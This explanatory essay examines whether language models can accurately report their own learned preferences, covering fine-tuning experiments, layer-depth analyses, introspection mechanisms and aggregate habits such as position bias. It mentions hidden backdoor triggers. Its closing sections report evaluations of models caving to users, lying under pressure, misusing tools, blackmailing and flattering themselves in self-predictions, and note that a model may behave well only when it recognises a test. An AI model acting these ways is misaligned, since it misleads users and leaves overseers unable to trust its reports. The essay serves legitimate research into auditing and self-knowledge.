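Questions about a hidden trigger name the behaviour and ask for the situation, and models do badly in that direction. Plunkett and colleagues asked in the easier direction, from situation to behaviour, but for much finer detail. They taught two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the preferences of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, Thor between refrigerators, and the film spy Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The options in each category differed on the same five numerical attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, where a positive weight means that more of the attribute is better.

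The training set had 50 choices per character, 5,000 in total. Each example showed two options and the one the character picked, but none included the weights.

### One purchase, worked through

A character's score for an option $x$ is

$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, $w_i$ is the character's weight for it, and $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the ends of the attribute's range. The fraction turns every attribute into a number between 0 and 1, so that decibels and gallons can go into one sum. The character picks the option with the higher score.

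The two vacuum systems below come from one of the researchers' prompts. The weights and ranges are illustrative.

| Attribute and range | Weight | System A | System B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, 500–1,000 air watts | 50 | 597 | 926 | 9.7 | 42.6 |
| Noise, 60–80 decibels | 80 | 68 | 65 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Dirt capacity, 2–7 gallons | −60 | 5 | 3 | −36.0 | −12.0 |
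| Hose reach, 30–50 feet | 30 | 45 | 31 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Filtration, 90–100% | −10 | 97 | 95 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| Total | | | | 21.2 | 47.1 |

Bourne buys system B. He likes noise and dislikes a large dirt tank. Random weights produce odd tastes like these as often as sensible ones, so a model can't work out his preferences from what people generally want in a vacuum cleaner.

Noise has the largest weight, but suction decides the purchase because the two machines differ by only three decibels. So "How much does noise matter to you?" and "What decided this purchase?" have different correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues wanted the answer to the first question.

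### From choices back to weights

Fine-tuning might not have taught the models exactly the weights that the researchers intended. To find out which weights the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices per character, each in its own context window, and fitted a logistic regression to the answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=c+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\hat w_i\,d_i,\qquad d_i=\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}.$$

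Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values on attribute $i$, and $c$ allows for a general lean towards one option. If a model playing Bourne tends to choose the louder machine when the other attributes are equal, $\hat w_i$ for noise is positive. The fitted $\hat w_i$ are the learned weights.

To collect the self-reports, the researchers showed the models another ten pairs of options per character, again in separate contexts. They asked the models to rate each of the five attributes from −100 to 100, according to "how heavily you believe you weighted" it, and told them not to give their decision. They discarded any answer that left out an attribute or invented one, then averaged the rest. They also asked the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the same questions.

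The table gives the correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets where they bear on the reports.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | .54 (.47 to .62) | .50 (.42 to .59) |
| Original model's reports with the fine-tuned model's learned weights | .10 (.02 to .19) | −.01 (−.09 to .08) |
| Reported with learned, after training in reporting | .74 (.68 to .80) | .75 (.69 to .81) |
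| Reported with native weights, before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| Reported with native weights, after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

The original models serve as the generic baseline and score close to zero. The fine-tuned models' ability to score .54 and .50 must therefore have come from the 5,000 choices, although no example described a preference.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the choice training on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. At every size, the models' choices reached a correlation of about .9 with the targets, but only the 32-billion model came to report its new preferences with any accuracy, and only late in training. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with clearly negative scores, so they tended to report disliking what they chose. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this. Negative scores are odder than scores of zero,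 because a model with no information about its preferences should make random errors rather than systematic ones.

### What a correlation of .54 amounts to

With a correlation of .54, the preference weights GPT-4o reports account for 29% (.54 squared) of the variance in the weights it actually uses, leaving 71% unaccounted for.

We can also ask how often a report gets the direction right, that is, whether the model correctly reports that a character wants more or less of something. If both sets of numbers were normally distributed around zero, the probability of matching signs would be

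$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 68% for $r=.54$, against 50% for guessing. The target weights were uniformly distributed, so this is only an approximation. If the five signs were independent, GPT-4o would get all of them right for about one character in seven. After training in reporting, the figures rise to roughly 76% per sign and one character in four. Most of the mistakes should fall on weak preferences, where the sign matters least.

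The errors are still large. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58, so guessing zero every time would typically be off by 58 points. Even after the best possible rescaling, reports that correlate with the weights at .54 would typically be off by about 49 points, and reports that correlate at .74 by about 39. An auditor could use such reports to sort strong likes from strong dislikes, but the numbers are too imprecise to quote.

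The rescaling matters because correlation ignores errors that shift or scale every report equally. Suppose a character's true weights are 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10, and the model reports 30, 10, −10, −30 and −40. Each report is 50 points too low and three have the wrong sign, yet the correlation is a perfect 1. Halving all the reports wouldn't lower it either. Ignoring scale is partly justified in Plunkett and colleagues' design, because doubling all of a character's weights wouldn't change any of its choices, so the choices can be used to infer only the weights' relative sizes. Atkinson and colleagues rescale learned weights so that the largest is always 100, which would let them measure errors in points, but their main score is also a correlation.

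The two groups also calculate their correlations differently. Plunkett and colleagues pool 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters, while Atkinson and colleagues correlate the five weights within each character and average the results. The .83 that Atkinson and colleagues report for Qwen3 therefore doesn't show that Qwen3 knows its preferences better than GPT-4o does.

Measurement error, by contrast, probably makes the .54 correlation understate how well the reports match the weights the model really uses, though by how much is hard to say. Fifty choices aren't enough to estimate five weights exactly, and the noise in those estimates lowers their correlation with the reports. For comparison, the best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

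### Whose preferences are they?

In each prompt, the model had to imagine that it was a character, so one could object that none of its answers are self-reports. On this view, GPT-4o has learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings as a fact about the character, just as it has learned that he murders Duncan.

The objection is fair about the word "self", but a model that picks flats with low ceilings whenever it plays Macbeth still has a disposition, and the researchers compared its reports with that behaviour. A character's preferences may also be more closely related to the model's own than the objection assumes. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, found an internal representation of preference in Gemma 3 27B that predicted which tasks the model would choose as a helpful assistant. The same representation predicted and steered its choices when it played other characters, including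 an evil one with nearly opposite tastes. Those characters had their preferences without fine-tuning, so random tastes in vacuum cleaners learned through fine-tuning might work differently. One test would be to ask the model, without any role-play, how much Macbeth cares about ceilings. If its answers were just as accurate, it would be reporting what it knows about a character, and its accuracy would not depend on its being the one making the choices.

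The more important effect of the role-play is that it makes the question easy. The name "Macbeth" appeared in all 50 of his training choices and appears again in the question. The question also lists the five attributes, so the model doesn't have to work out that it cares about ceiling height, only how much. A habit that a company trains into its assistant by accident has no such label, and nobody can list the relevant attributes before they know what the habit is. These experiments therefore test how precisely a model can report a preference once somebody has found the right question, and the failures with hidden triggers come mostly from not having that question.

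### One answer or the average of ten

Averaging ten answers cancels some of the noise in each, so an auditor who asks once should expect a lower accuracy than .54. How much lower depends on how well single answers agree with each other. If $r_1$ is the correlation for a single answer, $\rho$ the correlation between two single answers, and $n$ the number averaged, then under the usual assumption that the errors are independent,

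$$r_n=r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

A single answer would score about .52 if two answers correlate at .9, and about .40 if they correlate at only .5. Atkinson and colleagues average 24 answers, which raises the model's score a little more.

But averaging also brings the answers closer to the general weights the question asks about. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so the ten answers differed mainly because the prompts showed different pairs of options. A model shown Bourne's two vacuum systems might report a high weight for suction because suction decides that purchase, even if it matters less to his choices in general. Averaging over ten random pairs partly cancels such effects. The averaged score is therefore a good measure of whether the model has the information, but a poor guide to how far to trust a single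 answer.

### Fifty lessons in reporting

The scores of .74 and .75 came after more fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models 50 examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They used the target weights as the correct answers, rather than the weights the models had actually learned, to avoid training the models to report their departures from the targets. Those departures probably reflect ordinary common sense about what people like.

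Because of this choice, even a model that recited the targets perfectly would score only .84 or .87 against its learned weights, so .74 and .75 are closer to the maximum than they look.

The training could have revealed knowledge that the models already had, or it could have given them a new skill. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the "most carefully controlled positive result" of its kind, but warn that fine-tuning may solve a task by installing a mechanism specific to that task. The split between characters rules out the possibility that the examples supplied the answers, since none of the 250 weights in the fifty examples belongs to a character in the test. Information about the test characters' tastes was already in the models, and their reports reflected more of it after training, though the mechanism may well have been new.

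What the models learned from the examples is unclear. They must have learned more than to stretch their answers over the whole scale, because stretching doesn't change a correlation. Perhaps seeing 50 characters with bizarre tastes taught them to stop giving conventional answers. That would explain the gain on the taught preferences but not the similar gain on native ones, where conventional answers should often be right.

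The models could already report their taught preferences with moderate accuracy before they had seen any examples of reports, so a skill learned from such examples can't explain that accuracy. Causal bypassing could explain it, and both Plunkett and colleagues and Singh and colleagues leave that possibility open. The Qwen3 results count against one simple version of causal bypassing, in which any model that learns to choose by its preferences also learns to describe them accurately, because several of those models chose very well but reported badly.

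### Preferences that nobody taught

The last test used 100 new characters for whom the models had seen no choices, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 decisions per character. Accuracy rose from .46 and .40 to .71 and .70 after the training in reporting, so the benefit extends beyond preferences instilled by fine-tuning.

Accurate reports of preferences that common sense could predict are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than accurate reports in the test with random weights. If a model assumes that Valjean wants cheap cereal, it will choose the cheap box and also report a preference for low prices, and a stranger with the same common sense could have predicted both. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their Qwen3 models reported preferences more accurately than chance before any fine-tuning, and they suggest that such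 shared assumptions are the reason.

Other researchers have compared what models say they value (stated preferences) with what they choose (revealed preferences), mostly in models not fine-tuned for the purpose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used nearly the same regression but asked models about single decisions. Eight model configurations chose between drugs, policies or software packages with four attributes each, and named the attribute that mattered most. The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The models named the attribute that contributed most in the regression 61% of the time. This rate ranged from 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy to 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software.

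The 61% figure probably underestimates how often models name the main influence on their choice. Freedman and Toni define the decisive attribute by the choice that the regression predicts, and in a fifth of cases the model chose the other option. A model that gives a reason for its actual choice is unlikely to name the decisive attribute in those cases. Without them, the rate is about 76%. Even so, models often name something other than the main influence on a choice they have just made. Their reasons weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with "packaging symmetry", models gave it as their reason in only 0.3% of cases.

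A model can also state a preference accurately but act on it in only some kinds of situation. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked five anonymous frontier models which of 72 donation recipients they preferred. In separate queries, the models' advice to users about donations followed these preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations of .94 to .98. But asking a model which recipient it prefers is very similar to asking which one a user should support. The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred (by less than one percentage point in the case where the gap was reported in full), one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks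 with tools, the researchers detected no difference, though that test was too small to detect a subtle one.

Plunkett and colleagues compared the model's reports with choices of exactly the kind they had trained. Accurate reports therefore don't show whether Macbeth's taste for low ceilings would also affect how the model describes a flat or how hard it works to find him one.

How well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models in two ways: by asking in the abstract which of two values mattered more, and by observing choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the two rankings correlated at about .2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions,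 the correlation rose to about .7, because only its firm preferences counted. When models could answer this way in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they chose a side too rarely to give a meaningful ranking.

Plunkett's models always had to choose A or B and give each attribute a number. A model could report indifference with a zero, but it could not report that ceiling height matters only in a small flat. The formula adds up the attributes independently, so it leaves out preferences like this. The taught characters have none by construction, but models probably pick up some in ordinary training. A single number per attribute would describe those preferences inaccurately, even if the model could identify them correctly.

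## Where a disposition is stored in the network, and whether reports can reach it

The largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues trained learned to make good choices before it could report its preferences accurately. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, the accuracy of its reports rose from .25 to .83, while its choices, already good, improved only slightly. The prompts were the same at both checkpoints and named every attribute, so neither missing vocabulary nor the direction of the question can explain the rise. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the preferences had moved to a different part of the network.

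### Why depth might matter

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in this model. Each layer reads a list of numbers called the residual stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back for later layers to read. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. Information moves through the stack in one direction, so it can get back to the first layer only as text, when the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass.

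A network might be fine-tuned to choose vacuum cleaners for Jason Bourne, who likes noisy ones. To choose between two machines, it only has to favour "A" or "B", and a change in one of the last layers can cause that directly. To report that noise matters 80 out of 100, it needs a representation of Bourne's liking for noise, followed by layers that turn that representation into digits. Pretraining has presumably built those layers already. If fine-tuning stores the preference after them, it can still affect the choice, but those layers can't use it because they have already run.

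The hypothesis is that a model can report a disposition only if training stores it early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal reports to use it.

### Removing and freezing layers

Atkinson and colleagues had trained an adapter on every layer, so they could test this by ablation, removing part of a network to see what the model can no longer do. They switched the adapter off one layer at a time, starting from the first layer in one series and from the last in another, and measured choices and reports at each step. For each resulting curve, they marked the layer by which half the total change had occurred. These midpoints came 5 to 6 layers earlier at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000.

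That is a small shift in a model with 64 layers. The comparison is also between two points in one training run, so anything else that changed between them might explain the better reports. The researchers therefore chose in advance which layers could change, training some layers in each copy of a model and freezing the rest. They used Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and doesn't report its preferences accurately when all of them are trained.

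| Layers trained, out of 40 | Accuracy of reports |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Markedly better than with later layers included |
| All 40 | Negative |
| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |
| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |

The copies trained on the first 10 or more layers still scored at least .75 on choices. The copies trained on late layers are a control for adapter size, because an adapter on fewer layers has fewer weights, and that alone might have improved the reports. Training on late layers did not improve them.

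The copies trained on the last 25 to 35 layers could have used some of the same middle layers as the successful copies, but their reports were still negatively correlated with their choices. It seems that training relies on the late layers when they are trainable, and that this makes reports less accurate. Late storage may also explain why Atticus Wang and colleagues' models described their learned functions far better with an adapter on one early layer than with adapters on every layer, though the researchers attributed the gap to overfitting.

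If models fail to report a disposition because it is stored in late layers, reasoning before answering should help, because the model can write out what those layers compute and then process that text from the first layer. Atkinson and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight checkpoints with reasoning on, though they had trained them without it. The reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. This fits the hypothesis, but it comes from a single run, and other effects of reasoning could also explain it.

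### Whether choosing and reporting use the same weights

If a report is grounded, the weights that drive the choice should also drive the report. One way to find these weights is activation patching, in which researchers run a model twice, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Doing this separately for every component of an adapter takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the change in a component's activity by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activity.

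Atkinson and colleagues turned an adapter up gradually, from $\beta=0$ (off) to $\beta=1$ (fully on). They measured the loss $\mathcal L(\beta)$, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of the partly switched-on model. For choices, they measured it at the answer "A" or "B", and for reports at the digits of the ratings. The score for a matrix $s$ that carries part of the adapter is

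$$a_s=\sum_t \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_{s,t}^{(k)}\odot\nabla\mathcal L(\beta_k),\qquad \beta_k=\frac{k-\frac12}{K},$$

where $\delta_{s,t}^{(k)}$ is what the adapter computes for that matrix at token $t$ and step $k$, the gradient is taken with respect to the adapter's contribution at that point, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The averaging is necessary because the loss is zero at $\beta=1$, where the two models are identical. That is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero, and a single measurement at full strength would give every component a score of zero.

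Joining the scores for all matrices gives one vector for choosing and another for reporting. The cosine similarity between them measures how much the two tasks depend on the same parts of the adapter.

To compare accurate and inaccurate reporters, the researchers froze checkpoints 1000 and 3000 and trained a rank-2 adapter on top of each, for a character that neither had seen. The two adapters in a pair had the same training data and starting weights. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models scored at least .9 on choices, while report accuracy was below .3 on the early checkpoint and above .9 on the late one. Average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of .16 to .36 for the difference.

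The scores also showed which layers mattered most. For accurate reporters, they peaked at layer 38 on both tasks. For inaccurate reporters, they peaked at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing.

Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. If a model used separate weights for choosing and for describing its choices, switching on one set would do little to improve performance on the other task. This is evidence against causal bypassing in the accurate models, though a single matrix could still contain both sets.

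### How far the evidence goes

The method separates groups better than it separates individual models. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of .26 among accurate reporters and .10 among inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a random accurate reporter would outscore a random inaccurate one about 82% of the time, and about one accurate reporter in six would score below the inaccurate average. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence of accurate reporting, but low similarity as only weak evidence against it. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be right for an ungrounded reason.

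The 32 pairs are also not fully independent, because every adapter is built on one of two checkpoints from the same training run. The interval reflects variation between characters but not between training runs. Within checkpoint 1000 alone, similarity and report accuracy correlated at only .197 across 100 characters, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. The lower end of that correlation's interval was .006.

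The main comparison was fairly robust to other choices. Ten pairs chosen at random, without the selection rules, gave a gap of .21. Averaging over four to seven steps gave a gap of .26 to .31, but averaging over three or fewer gave only .06 to .10.

Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why preferences move to earlier layers during training. They speculate that the models with 4 and 8 billion weights get negative scores because they learn only a late representation, which doesn't support accurate reports, while the full 14-billion-weight model also learns an early one that does. This doesn't explain why the late representation produces reports opposed to the models' choices.

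Results from Google's Gemma 4 models support the claim about location but not the one about the delay. Across 15 training configurations, only runs of the 31-billion-weight model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In those runs, choices and reports improved together, while in others the reports never became accurate. The 31-billion-weight model's adapter with accurate reports stored its preferences early in the network, as Qwen3's did. The delay may therefore depend on the model or the training settings, and preferences stored late in the network may stay there for a whole run.

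In all these experiments, the preferences were weighted sums of five numbers, and the prompts named the character and the attributes. The researchers say it is unclear whether the results extend to more complicated reports.

### Early enough for what?

An independent experiment on facts shows that the best depth depends on the question. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught OLMo 7B invented facts and tested what it could infer from them. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model could infer that people in his city speak Japanese. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, it could name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

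The new fact about Doe's city is the first step of one inference, because the model must then look up the city's language. The new fact about the mayor is the second step of the other, because the model must first work out that the temple is in Tokyo. Training only the early layers produced the first inference but not the second, and training only the late layers did the reverse. The model appears to recall the two steps in order as it goes through the layers, so the fact about Doe's city has to be available before the late layers look up the language, while the fact about the mayor is needed only after the model has identified Tokyo.

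Reporting a preference resembles the John Doe inference, since the model has to recall the preference before it can put it into words. If the same logic applies, storing the preference in early layers should help, because later layers can then use it to form the report. Feng and colleagues also found that the order of training mattered. Models could draw implications from new facts only if, earlier in training, they had seen other facts before the implications of those facts. By analogy, a model might learn to describe behaviour only if its training texts show the behaviour before describing it, but nobody has tested this for self-reports.

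A model can retrieve information at different positions in the text, as well as at different depths in the network. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected fine-tuned weights into the original model and found two ways for a model to retrieve a fine-tuned fact. The model can add the information while it processes the name of the person involved, or recall it at the last position, just before it writes the answer. Some facts needed both, and for others either was enough. A model could retrieve Macbeth's taste in flats the first way, because every question includes his name, but it could not retrieve an assistant's unnamed habits that way.

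How the information is encoded matters too. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. A linear probe's ability to read a fact before fine-tuning predicted whether the fact would be active better than the model's ability to recall it did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read a model's preferences at the second layer, with a correlation of about .6. But the direction encoding them kept changing until about layer 26, so a later component tuned to the settled direction might miss the early version.

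Hidden triggers are hard to explain by depth alone. Gaperon-8B picks up its Latin trigger in the early layers, but probes for ordinary French didn't detect the signal until the last layer. The reversal curse also applies wherever in the network a trigger is stored. Depth could explain why a model fails to report a preference when asked about it directly, but it is unlikely to explain why the model can't name a trigger that is absent from the prompt.

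### What a probe can find and what a model reports

Researchers often show that a model contains information by training a probe to read it. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a probe could locate an altered sentence long before the model could report it. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each one learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had to answer without any examples.

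A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues repeated the test on three networks with random weights and no question in the prompt. With strong alterations, probes identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% by chance. Attention had carried a trace of the alteration to later tokens. When the researchers removed the sentence numbers without retraining the probes, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were relying partly on the format of the list.

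A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. When Rubin and colleagues altered the seventh layer of the finished model instead of the first, the probe still got 83.1% right, while the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%. The model still had 57 layers left to process the change. Perhaps the layers that pick up this kind of information are among the first few, and a change at the seventh layer comes too late for them to detect.

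On a similar task, Hahami and colleagues used the logit lens to track the answer through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This method applies the network's final output step to its state after each earlier layer, as if the network ended there. The correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. "Early enough" evidently means before the layers that read the information, and those layers differ between tasks and models.

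### Information that stops at a gate

Even when information arrives early enough to be reported, the model may not report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, detects an injected concept. Researchers injected concepts at layer 37 and examined the MLPs with transcoders, substitute components that break an MLP's computation into separate features. Features in the layers just after the injection, called evidence carriers, responded more strongly as the injection got stronger. They suppress a second set of features, the gates, which are mostly in layers 45 to 61 and push the model towards answering "No".

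Setting the 200 strongest gates back to their activity without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them was essential.

Detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely different layers. Detection worked best when the researchers injected concepts in the middle of the network. To test naming separately, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model complete the sentence. Naming improved as they moved the injection later. A late injection of "bread" can push directly towards the word "bread", so further layers don't need to interpret it.

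This qualifies the storage hypothesis and may help explain the contrast between traits and other dispositions. A trait such as risk-seeking might be stored in late layers and still be reported if the stored change itself makes the word "risky" more likely. A preference that only affects the choice between "A" and "B" doesn't make a descriptive word more likely, so the network needs further layers to convert it into one.

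Training affects the gates as well. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often without one (42.3%) as with one. In OLMo, the ability to tell the two apart appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Permanently adding a single trained vector to Gemma raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. The researchers think the vector mostly makes the model report more assertively, rather than giving it a new ability. Most of this evidence comes from one model, and the transcoders only approximate its computation.

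*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a similar division in small models from three families, this time among attention heads. "Gate heads" affect whether a model reports an injection, and "router heads" in a later layer affect which of ten positions it names. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gates suppressed reports even when the routers still carried the location.

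In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, no single attention head mattered much. The difference may come from the tasks, since reporting a position requires moving information between tokens, which only attention can do.

Concepts that the models located well produced changes that were, by one measure, only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger than those of other concepts, but the gate heads' queries responded to them 1.2 to 1.8 times more strongly. So whether a model reports a change depends partly on how well the change matches what these heads respond to, not only on its size.

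Other models lose the information closer to the output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. The model usually denied that anything had been injected, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The document didn't change the model's weights, so the ability must already have been there. With the document, the model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61, out of a possible 3.17.

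The information can even reach the output without affecting the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion weights that answered "yes" to every question about validity, and so was right exactly half the time. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid cases above invalid ones well (0.887), even though every gap was on the "yes" side of the threshold. An auditor could recover the answer by comparing the scores across questions, without looking inside the network.

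These experiments concern injected concepts and judgements of validity, so they don't show that a gate or a misplaced threshold holds back reports of learned preferences. Researchers could test this on Atkinson's checkpoint 1000 by training a single vector to make its reports more assertive, then testing the vector on characters left out of training. If accuracy rose sharply, the preferences were already available to the parts of the network that produce reports. If the model only became more confident in its wrong numbers, late storage would be the more likely explanation.

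## Position bias, verbal tics and other habits visible only in the aggregate

Some habits can't be detected in any single output. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two products at a time, and a tester gives it 1,000 pairs, each in both orders. In 1,240 of the 2,000 recommendations (62%), the assistant picks the product listed first, and it always gives a sensible reason, such as a longer guarantee or a quieter motor. If only the products mattered, it would recommend the same one in both orders, so it would pick the first-listed product exactly 1,000 times. The extra 240 picks mean that order decided the recommendation for at least 240 pairs.

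This is an aggregate habit, a tendency visible only as a rate over many outputs. Risk-seeking is also a rate, but each gamble is recognisable as one, whereas a recommendation of the first vacuum cleaner looks the same whether the assistant chose it for its position or its quality. By the measure applied to gambling earlier, one recommendation gives about 0.029 nats of evidence that the assistant favours the first position. An observer needs about 100 recommendations to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with six gambles. The assistant has even less evidence, because it sees each pair in one order and remembers none of its other conversations.

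A reasoning model could try to estimate how often it picks the first option by imagining choices. If it imagined 20 pairs and predicted each of its choices perfectly, it would expect to pick the first option 12 or 13 times. An unbiased model would pick the first option at least 12 times in a quarter of such trials, so the result would be only weak evidence of bias.

Models also have trouble predicting their own individual choices. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game in which a model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The researchers tell it that the answer was wrong and ask for a different one, so it has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often in this game than when the researchers told them only that the response had been lost. The researchers call this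 limited success and suspect that some of the models were making their choices more random instead of predicting their earlier answers.

### Asking models for their own rates

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar used nine evaluations to test whether models know how often they behave in certain ways. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. Others measured lying under pressure, misuse of tools, breaches of an airline's policy, blackmail in invented scenarios, and favouritism between demographic groups in decisions such as loans and parole. One evaluation measured how many exam questions the model got right.

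Each evaluation has several conditions, and a model's rate can differ between them. In the test of caving to users, the conditions are exam subjects, so a model might cave more often in law than in chemistry. The researchers measured these rates for twelve entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They then asked each model to predict its rate in every condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores zero.

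| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about the model itself | .04 |
| The same description, asked about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | .19 |
| Those same rates, read by a different model | .28 |
| The exact test items, asked about the model itself | .24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
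| The exact test items, averaging other models' answers about themselves | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no questions asked | .53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself in particular did not. When models saw the exact items, their answers correlated at .27 with their own behaviour and at .25 with the behaviour of other models. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would cave 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers didn't indicate where it would cave most. The average behaviour of the other models predicted its ranking of subjects with a correlation of .37.

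Some of these tests can reveal little self-knowledge because models mostly find the same exam subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam scores is specific to one model, compared with about 97% for breaches of the airline's policy. Even on the airline test, models predicted their own rates with a correlation of only .11 when they saw the test items. That result comes from seven conditions per model. The low correlation might also reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation, since the items showed only how each one began.

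The study also found a little information that could be specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for how other models behave, predictions made from the exact items still correlated with behaviour at .12, mostly because of the tests of favouritism and caving. They warn that this correlation is necessary for self-knowledge but doesn't establish it, since a model may read the items differently from other models.

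Asking about the model itself did change the level of the predictions. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, predictions were lower when the question was about the model than when it was about AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when made from a description and 9 points when made from the exact items. For exam scores, where a high rate is good, predictions were higher when the question was about the model. Blandfort and Pawar call this a self-flattering bias, though they added the analysis after seeing the results.

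The wording may account for some of this shift. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer zero when asked "would you", but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a check on the wording, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model, against 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question. Either way, a model's claim that it would never do something is weak evidence of how often it does so.

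### Larger models and training on one's own record

The frontier models showed no clear advantage in describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports beat those of the smaller models by .02, with a 95% interval from −.12 to .17. Blandfort and Pawar had decided in advance to rule out a meaningful advantage only if the whole interval was below .05, so they could not rule one out. Across the twelve entries, more capable models reported somewhat more accurately (a correlation of .48), but chance could easily produce that with so few models.

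The comparison also leaves out some of the most important behaviours. GPT-5.5 never misused a tool in any condition and never took the harmful action in the blackmail and related scenarios, so it had no differences between conditions to predict. The researchers say their controls can't detect whether a model recognises a test and behaves well only there. They used reasoning only at low effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

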